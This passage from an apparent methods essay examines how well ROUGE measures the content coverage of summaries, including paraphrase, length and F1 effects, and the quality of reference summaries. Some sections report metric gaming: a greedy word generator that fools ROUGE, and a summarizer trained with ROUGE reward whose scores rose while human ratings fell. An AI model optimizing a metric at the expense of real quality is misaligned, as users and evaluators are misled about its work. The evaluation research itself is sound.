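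Something like this seems to happen on TAC 2008. Across individual summaries, ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with pyramid scores, which do measure shared information. Deutsch and Roth also recalculated ROUGE using only noun phrases, which leaves out what happened to the people and things in the story. They compared the result with NIST's "responsiveness" ratings of how well a summary meets a request for information. The correlation was 0.45 for individual summaries and 0.79 for system averages. Ordinary ROUGE, which counts every word, did scarcely better, with 0.49 and 0.80.

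Deutsch and Roth see this as a reason to distrust correlations, and they say the noun-phrase score is clearly not a good metric. They are right about what the score measures directly. But the result also supports the more modest claim that naming the right things correlated with giving useful information in these systems' output.

The 2020 version includes a small direct test of whether ROUGE and shared facts increase together, comparing an older neural summarizer with a newer one on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 39.2 to 41.9, and an F1 score that counted only matching combinations of subject, verb and object rose from 5.8 to 7.1. Both scores were higher for the newer system, but the relative gain was 7 percent on ROUGE and 22 percent on the combinations. The test covers only one pair of systems, and the 2021 version omits it.

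The link between topics and facts is probably strongest for extractive systems, which copy whole sentences and so can't easily pick up the words "pump" and "plant" without also picking up a statement about them. An LLM can write a sentence that names the plant, the pump and the town but says nothing definite, or says something false. If a system was built or trained to get high ROUGE scores, the topics its summaries mention may not indicate at all which facts they include.

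### High scores without the content

In *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool*, Sjöbergh (2007) deliberately fooled ROUGE. He built a simple statistical model of how often words occurred in the source and which words followed which, then picked words greedily to make a "summary". The results got high ROUGE scores, though no human reader would have considered them good. He could also adapt the method to different ROUGE settings.

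A badly written summary can still cover the content, but a string of frequent words doesn't state any facts. A reader of "plant water homes pump Eastfield" learns what the story is about, but someone checking it against the Eastfield checklist would have to answer "no" to every item.

Training a model on ROUGE can push it in the same direction even when no one intends to cheat. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one summarizer the usual way, to predict the next word of human references. They trained another by reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third on a mixture of the two. People rated the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well they captured the article's important parts.

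| Training | ROUGE-1 F1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest human ratings. The relevance rating matters most because it is close to a measure of source coverage, and it fell by 0.8 points while ROUGE-1 rose by almost 3. Some of that drop may reflect raters' annoyance at the writing, which often broke into short fragments towards the end. Still, the mixed model beat the ordinarily trained model on all three measures, so ROUGE can be a useful training signal when something else keeps the model writing normal sentences.

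Selecting summaries by ROUGE has similar limits. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had a language model write many summaries of the same Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked early and at a low level. Selecting with a model trained on people's choices between summaries improved results more, and kept improving them up to a larger number of candidates. People judged overall quality, so the results don't isolate coverage, but they show that the top-scoring summary in a large batch may score highest because of something readers don't value.

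Fixing false statements may raise ROUGE only slightly. Jeong and colleagues had an LLM correct errors in summaries of film scripts, using feedback on individual facts. Their own factuality score rose by 14.0 points on one dataset and 12.3 on another, while ROUGE rose by 2.1 and 2.5, though the scales differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Separately, they compared metrics with human ratings of factuality. The rank correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.25 on summaries of short stories and −0.20 on summaries of whole books. Accuracy and coverage are different, but a summary that gets a fact wrong hasn't covered it, so these results also matter when ROUGE is used to measure coverage.

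### The same facts in other words

ROUGE can also make the opposite error, giving little or no credit to a candidate that has the same content as the reference but different wording, as with "officers shot dead an armed man". This happens more often when people and models reword more freely.

Reference summaries contain a good deal of wording that isn't in the source. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) counted the words and word pairs in human summaries that never appear in the article. They found about 17 percent of single words and 54 percent of word pairs were new in summaries of CNN news stories, compared with 36 and 83 percent in XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

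These percentages set a rough limit on how high extractive systems can score. If 83 percent of the word pairs in a reference don't occur in the article, a summary made of copied sentences can't get a ROUGE-2 recall much above 0.17. An abstractive system can exceed that only by using some of the same new wording as the reference writer. Some new pairs come from paraphrasing, but others appear when the writer cuts a word from the middle of a sentence or includes a fact that isn't in the article.

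A more direct test is to score one person's summary against other people's. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, did this for DUC 2004, comparing one human reference for each set of articles with the other three. The human summaries averaged 39.9 percent on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 percent on ROUGE-2. ICSISumm, the extractive system from Hong and colleagues' comparison, scored 38.4 and 9.8 percent on the same task under similar settings. If these scores measured coverage, a program that copies sentences would cover the content of people's summaries about as well as another person does.

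Schluter also built extracts by using the reference summaries to choose the sentences that would score highest. The best of these extracts reached about 50 percent on ROUGE-1 and nearly 20 percent on ROUGE-2, well above the human summaries. The gap comes partly from wording and partly from choice of content, since the human writers couldn't see which facts the others would select. Schluter doesn't separate the two effects.

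The ROUGE-2 figure suggests that wording plays a large part. If each word had a 40 percent chance of matching, independently of its neighbours, about 16 percent of adjacent word pairs would match ($0.4 \times 0.4$), but only 9.4 percent did. Many of the matching words therefore have different words around them, as one would expect if they were mostly stop words and topic words.

Both kinds of error appear in an example from Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*. The reference is a summary of the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate follows its wording closely but has the astronauts land on Mars and collect Martian samples. Another gets the destination right and uses different words, with "main goal" for "primary purpose" and "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". The guide predicts that the Mars version would score higher but gives no numbers.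 Counting the words without stemming confirms the prediction:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mars version | 31/56 = 0.55 | 24/55 = 0.44 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 23/56 = 0.41 | 10/55 = 0.18 |

The paraphrase doesn't deserve full marks, since it leaves out the two astronauts' names. But 13 of its 23 matches are words such as "the", "of" and "and", so it gets very little credit for the facts it does include. The false summary's lead over the paraphrase is larger with ROUGE-2.

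If paraphrasing lowered every system's score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect comparisons between systems. Ganesan (2018) makes roughly this point in *ROUGE 2.0*, calling ROUGE's problems much less critical when researchers compare several systems on the same task. That is reasonable for similar systems, but not when one system copies and another rewrites, because a reference that stays close to the source will share more words with the copy even when both cover the same facts.

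### Stemming, synonyms and word vectors

The oldest fix is stemming, but it can't match different words that have the same meaning, as in the reworded court sentence. It can also create false matches. For example, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

People usually take a ROUGE recall of 0.30 to mean that a candidate summary captured 30 percent of the reference's content. Ganesan argues that this number is often too low because ROUGE ignores synonyms. ROUGE 2.0 therefore looks words up in WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. In Ganesan's example, the reference is "The phone is very lightweight. The display is also very bright and clear." The candidate is "Lightweight phone. Bright screen. Screen is very clear." It covers every point in the reference but calls the display a screen.

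| Setting | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.462 |
| With synonyms | 0.538 |
| Without stop words | 0.800 |
| Without stop words, with synonyms | 1.000 |

The combination gives the right answer here, but synonyms account for the smaller part of the improvement. Most of the missing score was due to words like "the", "also" and "and", which a terse summary doesn't need.

For nouns, ROUGE 2.0's default list also accepts some broader and narrower terms as matches. "Vehicle" could then match "ambulance", or "animal" match "dog", even though the candidate summary has lost a detail. Ganesan doesn't compare ROUGE 2.0 with human judgments, so it's unclear from the paper whether most of the added matches are good. ROUGE 2.0 also offers a "topic" version that counts only chosen types of word, such as nouns and adjectives. This version is meant to measure shared topics, which Deutsch and Roth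 say ordinary ROUGE already largely does.

METEOR, an older metric, matches words by stem, synonym and paraphrase as well as by spelling, so it gives indirect evidence on the effect of synonyms. In Deutsch and Roth's comparison, its correlation with pyramid scores for individual summaries was 0.63, against 0.59 for ROUGE-1. Other differences between the two metrics may explain some of this small improvement. METEOR's correlation with ROUGE-1 was 0.91, so the extra matches hardly changed which summaries scored well.

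Another approach replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. *Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE* (Ng and Abrecht, 2015) does this with word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words appear in large collections of text. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, so "screen" can earn partial credit for "display". Unfortunately, "Monday" and "Thursday" also appear in similar contexts, as do "rose" and "fell", so a metric like this will tend to give partial credit for some of the mistakes that matter most.

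In Kulkarni and colleagues' study of Indian languages, a method that paired each word with the one whose vector was closest had a correlation of 0.15 with human ratings of coverage for individual summaries, compared with 0.28 for ROUGE-2 recall without stop words. The comparison favours ROUGE because the researchers had picked the best of 48 ROUGE settings, but it provides no evidence that matching single words by similarity solves the problem.

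Researchers are still developing repairs of this kind. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on personalized language models, uses a "paraphrase-aware" ROUGE that lets paraphrases match by replacing the exact match with a similarity between 0 and 1. The total is still divided by the number of units in the reference. The result depends on the program that computes the similarities, so papers also need to report which one they used.

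None of these repairs addresses false matches, and they can make them worse. Suppose the reference says "police killed the gunman" and the summary says "the attacker killed officers". With exact matching, they share only "the" and "killed", so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.5. If a synonym list matches "attacker" with "gunman" and "officers" with "police", recall rises to 1. The synonym matches are correct because both sentences are about the same people, but the summary reverses who killed whom.

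### Texts with fixed terms

Exact matching should miss less when writers have little freedom to change their words. For example, a patent that introduces a "fastening member" normally keeps calling it that, because switching to "clip" could suggest a different part or narrow the scope of the invention. Someone summarizing the patent has good reason to keep the term too. Two summaries that mention the same part will then usually use the same name for it, so ROUGE will count a match that it might have missed in a news story. The same argument applies to drug names and to defined terms in contracts.

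Overlap can be much higher when the wording hardly varies, as it does in work on company reports. In Zmandar and colleagues' data, the references are passages taken directly from the annual reports, and the best system tries to find where such a passage begins and then copies from there. When both texts come from the same passage, whole runs of words match. The system's F1 scores were 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.37 on ROUGE-2, so ROUGE-2 was about three quarters of ROUGE-1. In the DUC 2004 news task, where people wrote the references in their own words, it was only about a quarter. The settings differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

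Fixed terms don't prevent false matches. If a patent always calls a part the "fastening member", every summary will contain that term, including one that attaches the part to the wrong place, so the shared vocabulary raises the scores of both good and bad summaries. When comparing coverage, ROUGE has a good chance of separating summaries that mention different parts, but very little chance of separating those that mention the same parts and say different things about them.

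### Controlled rewrites

The cleanest way to measure the effect of paraphrase is to reword a summary, keep everything else the same, and score it again. Kulkarni and colleagues did this by asking GPT-4.1 to rewrite human summaries with different vocabulary and sentence structure, at about the same length and without adding or removing information. Two native speakers of each language then checked the rewrites for meaning, grammar, clarity and detail, and the researchers kept only those that both approved.

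A metric that measured coverage would barely change on these rewrites. COMET, which was trained on human ratings of translations, came close to this and was also stable when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. ROUGE was more sensitive than COMET or BERTScore to the study's alterations overall. That isn't always a fault, because the alterations included damage that a good metric should respond to, such as deleted sentences and spelling errors. But ROUGE also responds to a change of spelling when the meaning stays the same, which is a fault.

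A test in *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3, an open-weight LLM, to expand summaries of scientific papers without adding information, and to condense them while keeping the content. Scores on all the word-overlap metrics, including ROUGE, fell steadily as the summaries got longer. The researchers count this as a failure because the content was supposed to stay the same. But they don't describe any human check that it did, and condensing a summary that is already short can easily remove a detail. Expanding a summary also introduces new words and makes it longer, and either change alone can lower a ROUGE F1 score.

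## How summary length changes the score

Extra words affect recall and F1 differently. Recall divides the number of matches by the number of words in the reference, which doesn't depend on the candidate's length. A word added to the end of the candidate raises recall if it matches a reference word that had no match yet, and otherwise leaves recall unchanged. Adding words to the end can't lower ROUGE-2 recall either, but inserting a word in the middle of a sentence can, because it may split a matching pair.

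In the extreme case, a system copies the whole source, and a reader would not call the result a summary. Verma and Lee (2017), in *Extractive Summarization*, scored complete news articles from DUC against 100-word human summaries. ROUGE-1 recall averaged 0.91 for both DUC 2001 and DUC 2002. For DUC 2004, where each task has about ten articles, they joined the articles and got 0.94. No system that only copies sentences from these sources can get higher recall.

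ROUGE-2 recall for the same copies was much lower, at 0.56 for the single articles and 0.47 for the joined ones. A full copy leaves out nothing that the source says, but the references contain many word pairs that aren't in the source. The ceiling also varies a lot between articles. In the 2002 data, full copies scored from 0.22 to 0.85, so a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.2 could be nearly the best possible score for one article and a poor score for another.

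### What F1 does with extra words

Suppose a candidate of $n$ words has $M$ matches with a reference of $m$ words. Recall is $M/m$ and precision is $M/n$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{M}{n}\times\frac{M}{m}}{\frac{M}{n}+\frac{M}{m}}=\frac{2M}{m+n}$$

F1 includes the candidate's length in its denominator, so copying the whole source gives a low score. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) give average lengths of about 760 words for CNN articles and 46 for their reference summaries in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. Even if a copy of an article of that length matched every word of the reference, its F1 would be only 92/806, or 0.11.

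With more ordinary lengths, recall and F1 can disagree about which candidate is better. Here the reference has 50 words:

| Candidate | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 words | 35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The longer candidate scores higher on recall, while the shorter one scores higher on F1. If the matches reflect shared facts, the longer candidate covers more of the reference, and anyone who reads F1 as coverage will wrongly pick the shorter one.

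F1 doesn't punish all extra length, though. If $k$ more words bring $j$ more matches, F1 rises whenever

$$\frac{j}{k}>\frac{M}{m+n}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

So for F1 to rise, the match rate among the new words must be more than half the current F1. In the table, the 50 extra words needed a match rate above 25 percent, but only 10 of them matched (20 percent), so F1 fell. A candidate with an F1 of 0.40 needs only a little over 20 percent, which is easy to reach when "the" and "of" count as matches. As a summary grows, fewer easily matched reference words remain, and eventually the match rate drops below the threshold. F1 should therefore rise with length at first and then fall.

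### From word limits to F1

DUC dealt with length by setting a limit. If every candidate and every reference has exactly 100 words, then $m=n$, and recall, precision and F1 are equal. This only works if the limit is in words. DUC 2004 set it at 665 bytes, so a system that used shorter words could fit more of them in, and Hong and colleagues note that this has a noticeable effect on ROUGE, especially on recall. They instead cut every summary at 100 words, which is fair to systems designed for that length, but a system designed to write 150-word summaries loses the last third of each one.

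Neural summarizers then began to determine the length of their own summaries. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers mostly abandoned fixed lengths from 2015 onwards. A 2016 paper by Nallapati and colleagues proposed F1 in place of recall because recall favours longer summaries, and other researchers on neural summarization adopted F1 without further discussion. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) gives another reason, that neural abstractive systems can learn when to stop writing. SummaRuNNer itself always extracted three sentences, and its recall was high at the expense of precision.

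For a while, some papers used both F1 and recall. *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) reports F1 on full-length output for CNN/DailyMail, but recall for a set of *New York Times* articles, with each generated summary cut to the length of its reference.

When summaries had a fixed length limit, a higher score meant that a system had used the same space better. When summaries are scored with F1 and have no length limit, a higher score can also mean that the system's summaries happen to be closer to the length at which F1 peaks.

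### Measuring the effect of length

Sun and colleagues tested how summary length affects ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail by having four systems produce summaries of different lengths. One copied the opening sentences of the article, one picked sentences at random, one (TextRank) picked the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, and one was a neural summarizer. The three simple systems produced summaries of 50 to 300 words, and the neural one stopped at about 150.

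ROUGE recall kept rising with length, even for summaries made of random sentences. F1 rose steeply and then slowly declined, and past 100 words no system scored higher than it had with shorter summaries. Most neural systems of the time wrote fewer than 100 words, where F1 was still rising or levelling off. At these lengths, F1 often gave longer summaries higher scores, although it was meant to remove their advantage.

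To correct for length, Sun and colleagues divide a system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences with the same average length. A result of 1.40 means the system scored 40 percent higher than random selection. They applied this to 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the F1 of random selection rose from 0.245 to 0.296, so length alone added about 5 ROUGE points.

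| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 at that length | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.33 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.26 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| Neural extractor | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| Same extractor, sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |

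On plain F1, TextRank scores higher when its summaries are longer, and the neural extractor scores lower when its sentences are compressed. Normalizing the scores reverses both results. The compressed version rises from near the bottom of the 16 systems to third place. The baseline that takes the first three sentences of the article, which many neural systems had failed to beat, falls from fourth to eleventh.

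The correction helps show which system chooses content well for the length of its summary, but not which summary covers more content. Compressing an 82-word extract to 43 words probably removes some facts along with the padding, yet the normalized score can still rise. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that short summaries can more easily beat their random baseline by a large margin, so the method may overcorrect and favor short summaries.

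A small test with people suggests that the longer summaries did contain more. Workers rated the informativeness of opening-sentence extracts of different lengths, each shown beside a reference that they were to assume captured all the key points. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average rating rose from 4.13 with a 50-word limit to 5.22 with a 110-word limit. Dividing out the effect of length therefore also removes some credit for real coverage.

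### Longer summaries in RoSE

The RoSE benchmark allows a more direct check, because it has human ACU scores (the share of the reference's facts that a candidate states) for 12 systems on CNN/DailyMail. The references averaged 55 words, and every system wrote more than that. The last column of the table below is a rough estimate of ROUGE-1 recall, calculated from F1 and the average lengths with the formula above. The other figures come from Liu and colleagues.

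| System | Average words | ACU score | Normalized ACU | ROUGE-1 F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.5 | 34.9 | 45.5 | 55 |
| MatchSum | 75.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 43.8 | 52 |
| BART | 71.0 | 38.8 | 32.3 | 44.0 | 50 |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.4 | 34.1 | 45.2 | 45 |

MatchSum, which extracts sentences, covered more of the reference than BART, a neural abstractive system, but its F1 was slightly lower. The F1 gap is only 0.2 points, so it would be safer to say that F1 missed the difference than that it reversed it. GSum and GLOBAL are a clearer case. GSum's summaries were 40 percent longer and stated 8 percentage points more of the reference's facts, yet the two systems' F1 scores differ by just 0.3 points. Estimated recall puts all four systems in the same order as the ACU scores. (Liu and colleagues collected ACU scores for 500 articles and calculated length and F1 on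 the whole test set, so small differences between the columns don't mean much.)

Length doesn't explain everything. Another system, BRIO, wrote slightly less than BART, at 69.6 words, and still had an ACU score of 44.0.

Summary length can be a product of tuning for ROUGE. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) introduces GLOBAL, a modified version of beam search, the usual procedure for building a summary word by word while keeping several promising drafts. With ordinary beam search, researchers tune settings that control length. On CNN/DailyMail, this produced summaries averaging 82 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 68 for the references and 65 for GLOBAL. According to the paper, ordinary beam search had to lengthen its summaries to get higher ROUGE scores, which made them bloated.

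### Whether coverage should include a length penalty

The length penalty in the normalized ACU score changes how the systems rank. GLOBAL, whose summaries were almost exactly as long as the references, has the lowest ACU score of the 12 systems but the fifth-highest normalized score. It also ranks fifth on ROUGE-1 F1.

Some penalty for length is reasonable, since a summary is supposed to save the reader time. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, separately for each dataset, choosing the value that removed the correlation between length and normalized score rather than estimating how much time readers lose. A candidate twice as long as its reference keeps 82 percent of its score on XSum, 61 percent on CNN/DailyMail and 14 percent on the chat dialogues of SAMSum. The same facts in the same number of words can therefore get very different scores depending on which other summaries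 were in the dataset.

The penalty can also rank a less complete summary higher. Suppose one candidate states every fact in a 55-word reference but takes 110 words, and another states 65 percent of them in 55 words. With the CNN/DailyMail setting, the complete summary scores 0.61 and the incomplete one 0.65. Some readers would prefer the shorter summary, perhaps rightly, even though it covers less.

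Sun and colleagues considered penalizing summaries whose length differs from the reference's, but rejected the idea because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. That assumption is especially problematic when measuring source coverage. In the Eastfield story, a candidate that adds where to get bottled water would lose as many points for the extra length as one that added the same amount of padding.

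A length penalty therefore belongs in a measure of efficiency or overall quality, and coverage is easier to interpret without one. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality. People can also adjust for length by judgment instead of by formula. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one had to imagine that those lengths were the writers' limits and decide which writer had made better use of the tokens allowed.

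### LLM summaries and the prompt

The length of an LLM's summary depends heavily on the wording of the request. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had a small Llama 3 model summarize video transcripts. Its summaries averaged 162 words when the prompt didn't mention length, 127 when it asked for a "short" summary and 343 when it asked for a "long" one. Against a 55-word reference, a 127-word summary can get an F1 of at most 0.60, and a 343-word summary at most 0.28. According to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025), most LLM summaries are longer than the reference, by amounts that vary with the model and the dataset.

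Summary length can have a large effect on ROUGE. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) varied only the length of the example summaries in the prompt. With examples of 5, 10 and 20 words, Llama 2's ROUGE-1 scores were 68.1, 76.1 and 70.4, and GPT-4 Turbo's were 70.1, 75.5 and 67.7. Which model scores higher can therefore depend on the length of the examples.

F1 can also stay almost the same when coverage changes a lot. Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, tested 17 LLMs on seven datasets with output lengths of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Average ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.241, 0.250 and 0.249, and they take the peak at 100 tokens as a sign that this length is best for content coverage. But the formula for F1 suggests that the 150-token summaries cover more. Suppose the reference has 60 words and, for simplicity, each token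 is a word. An F1 of 0.241 at 50 words then means about 13 matches, and 0.249 at 150 words means about 26, so recall would double from 0.22 to 0.44.

Researchers can reduce the effect of length by asking for summaries of a particular length. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only references of 95 to 105 words and told the models to write about 100 words. This makes ROUGE scores easier to compare, but it left only 286 of 2,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 of 2,000 from WikiSum, and references of that length may not be typical.

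Models don't always write summaries of the requested length. Retkowski and Waibel's model averaged 98 words when they asked for 100, but only 170 when they asked for 200. Limiting the number of sentences controls length less well. In Goyal and colleagues' study, GPT-3 followed the sentence limit 98 percent of the time, but its sentences on CNN articles averaged 23 words, compared with 16 for BRIO. When Retkowski and Waibel asked for a single sentence, they got one of about 50 words.

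### Reporting length with the score

Papers that use ROUGE as evidence of coverage should report recall, precision and average length together, for the references as well as the candidates. Precision and length show how much text the system used to reach its recall. For a single summary, recall divided by precision gives the candidate's length as a multiple of the reference's. In the 50-word example, recall was 0.70 and precision was 0.35, so the candidate was twice as long as the reference. The calculation is only approximate for scores averaged over many summaries, so papers still need to state the lengths.

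For LLMs, the prompt and the actual output lengths also matter. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025), a paper on controlling length, reports the average gap between requested and actual length alongside ROUGE. If the budget allows, it is even better to run each system at several lengths, because if one system has higher recall at every length, its lead doesn't come from writing more.

Knowing the lengths of summaries can also rule out length as the reason one system covers more than another. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in RoSE, GPT-3's and BART's summaries both averaged 69.5 words, but GPT-3's contained 27 percent of the facts in the reference summaries and BART's contained 37 percent.

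## The reference as the standard, and how LLM summaries depart from it

GPT-3's and BART's summaries were equally long, so GPT-3 must have used some of its words on things that weren't in the reference. Those words may have been padding, or other facts from the article that a reader would want just as much. ROUGE can't distinguish the two, because it compares the summary only with the reference.

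### One writer's choice of content

A reference records what one person chose to include, and another careful person might have chosen differently. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had five people summarize each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which 5.4 were highlighted by at least one person but only 0.6 by three or more.

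These averages imply that each person highlighted about 1.6 sentences and that any two people had about 0.4 in common. If one person's highlights were the standard, another person's would cover less than a quarter of them. Agreement on facts was probably higher, since news articles repeat facts and two people can highlight different sentences that contain the same one.

In another version of the task, the writers had to answer three given questions in their summaries. Three or more people then agreed on an average of 1.4 sentences, and one person's highlights covered about 45 percent of another's. So some of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "Summarize this article", which doesn't specify who will read the summary or why. A resident of Eastfield wants to know when the water will be back, while an engineer might care more about the pump.

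The pyramid method allows for sensible differences in which content a summary includes. With a single reference, a candidate summary with different but well-chosen content loses as much recall as one with badly chosen content.

### Where the references come from

The references in the most common datasets are existing news text, not summaries commissioned for the dataset. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites printed with their articles. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article and gives the summarizer only the rest. That opening sentence can contain a name or figure that the rest of the article never repeats, which a summarizer can match only by guessing.

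That mismatch also affects systems trained on the data. When Goyal and colleagues gave complete BBC articles to a version of BRIO trained on XSum, about 30 percent of its summaries were very poor. One consisted only of a photo credit followed by the name of a school campus.

Some references aren't summaries. Kryściński and colleagues searched CNN/DailyMail for obvious faults, such as web code, placeholder text and links to other stories, and found them in 4.2 percent of the test set. One reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read another article, about his team's Christmas party. A candidate summary that repeated this invitation would get a higher ROUGE recall.

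Even the clean references often get poor ratings from people. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate references and system summaries for 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The workers considered only 37 percent of the XSum references faithful to the article, compared with 84 percent for CNN/DailyMail. For relevance, on a scale of 1 to 5, the XSum references averaged 3.00, while summaries from an instruction-tuned GPT-3 (one trained further to follow requests) averaged 4.28. On CNN/DailyMail, the references averaged 3.94 and the GPT-3 summaries 4.60.

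An example from the same paper shows what this does to ROUGE. The article is about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. Its reference says that the bag is too exclusive to be brought into a store, that experts call it a very good investment, that its value only rises, and that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of the brand. It doesn't give the price. The paper prints three other summaries, and counting their words without stemming gives these scores:

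| Summary | Reference's five facts that it states | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | Two | 24/37 = 0.65 |
| Freelance writer | One | 17/37 = 0.46 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | Part of one | 7/37 = 0.19 |

The top-scoring summary falsely calls the bag the most expensive in the world and ends with a stray question about the article's main idea. The lowest-scoring one correctly reports the price, the rubies and the bag's appeal to collectors. As a ranking of reference coverage, though, the ROUGE scores are in the right order. They mislead only if the reader takes them as a guide to what matters in the article. (The first summary is also the longest, but F1 gives the same order.)

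### What happens when the reference changes

*References Matter* (2025) tests how much the choice of reference affects comparisons between systems. It uses three datasets that have several human references for each source:

- SummEval, with 100 news articles, 11 references each, and summaries from 16 older systems and four LLMs
- GUMSum, with 48 documents from 12 genres, five references each, and summaries from the four LLMs
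- a DUC 2004 task, with 489 news articles, mostly four references each, and summaries of at most 75 characters from the four LLMs

The LLMs were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two small open-weight models. The researchers drew one reference at random for each document, scored every system against it, and ranked the systems by average score. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which would be 1 if the choice of reference made no difference.

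| Metric | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

(BLEURT is a language model that researchers trained on human ratings to score one text against another.)

SummEval's 20 systems form 190 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.51 means that about 47 pairs change order, on average, between one draw of references and the next. With BERTScore, about 20 pairs do. The coefficients in the other two columns are much less precise because four LLMs form only six pairs, and reversing one pair moves the coefficient by 0.33.

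*References Matter* suggests that the tight length limit may explain why ROUGE was almost perfectly stable on DUC 2004. Another likely reason is that the LLMs' ROUGE-1 scores were further apart there. Against all the references, they ranged from 37.4 to 47.7 on DUC 2004, but only from 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval. A change of reference is unlikely to reverse a lead of ten points, though it can easily reverse one of half a point. The DUC averages also cover about five times as many articles, which probably adds to the stability.

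Adding references makes ROUGE more stable. On SummEval, when ROUGE used the best match among the references, it needed five to ten of them to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references worked better, and ROUGE-L then became more stable than BERTScore once there were more than three.

Most researchers have only one reference per source, but they can also reduce random variation by scoring more articles. This won't remove a bias that all the references share. If every highlight on a news site is clipped and assumes that the reader can see the headline, scoring against a hundred thousand highlights will favour clipped summaries as much as scoring against a hundred.

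*References Matter* also scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights against SummEval's ten other references, which crowd workers wrote from guidelines. On the word-overlap metrics, the highlights scored below every system's output, with one exception. So the machine summaries were closer in wording to the crowd workers' references than the official references were.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. A metric that counted the words in each summary would rank the systems identically whatever the reference. BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval, but with one reference it agreed less well with people's ratings of individual summaries than ROUGE did.

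### GPT-3 and the case against ROUGE

People who argue that ROUGE fails on LLM summaries often cite Goyal and colleagues, who in 2022 tested text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned GPT-3. They compared it with BRIO, which its developers had trained separately on each news dataset, and with T0, which was trained on many tasks, including CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

For the human comparison, they collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles published between March and June 2022, so that none of the systems would have seen them. Three people read each article's summaries and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The table shows how often each system won a majority vote, in percent.

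| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO on ROUGE in every standard test set, using 500 articles from each. The reported typical gap of 7 ROUGE-L points fits the CNN articles (24.7 for GPT-3 and 31.4 for BRIO), but the gap was 11 points on DailyMail and 20 on XSum. This failure was surprising because researchers had thought that ROUGE was unreliable for small differences but could be trusted for gaps of 5 points or more.

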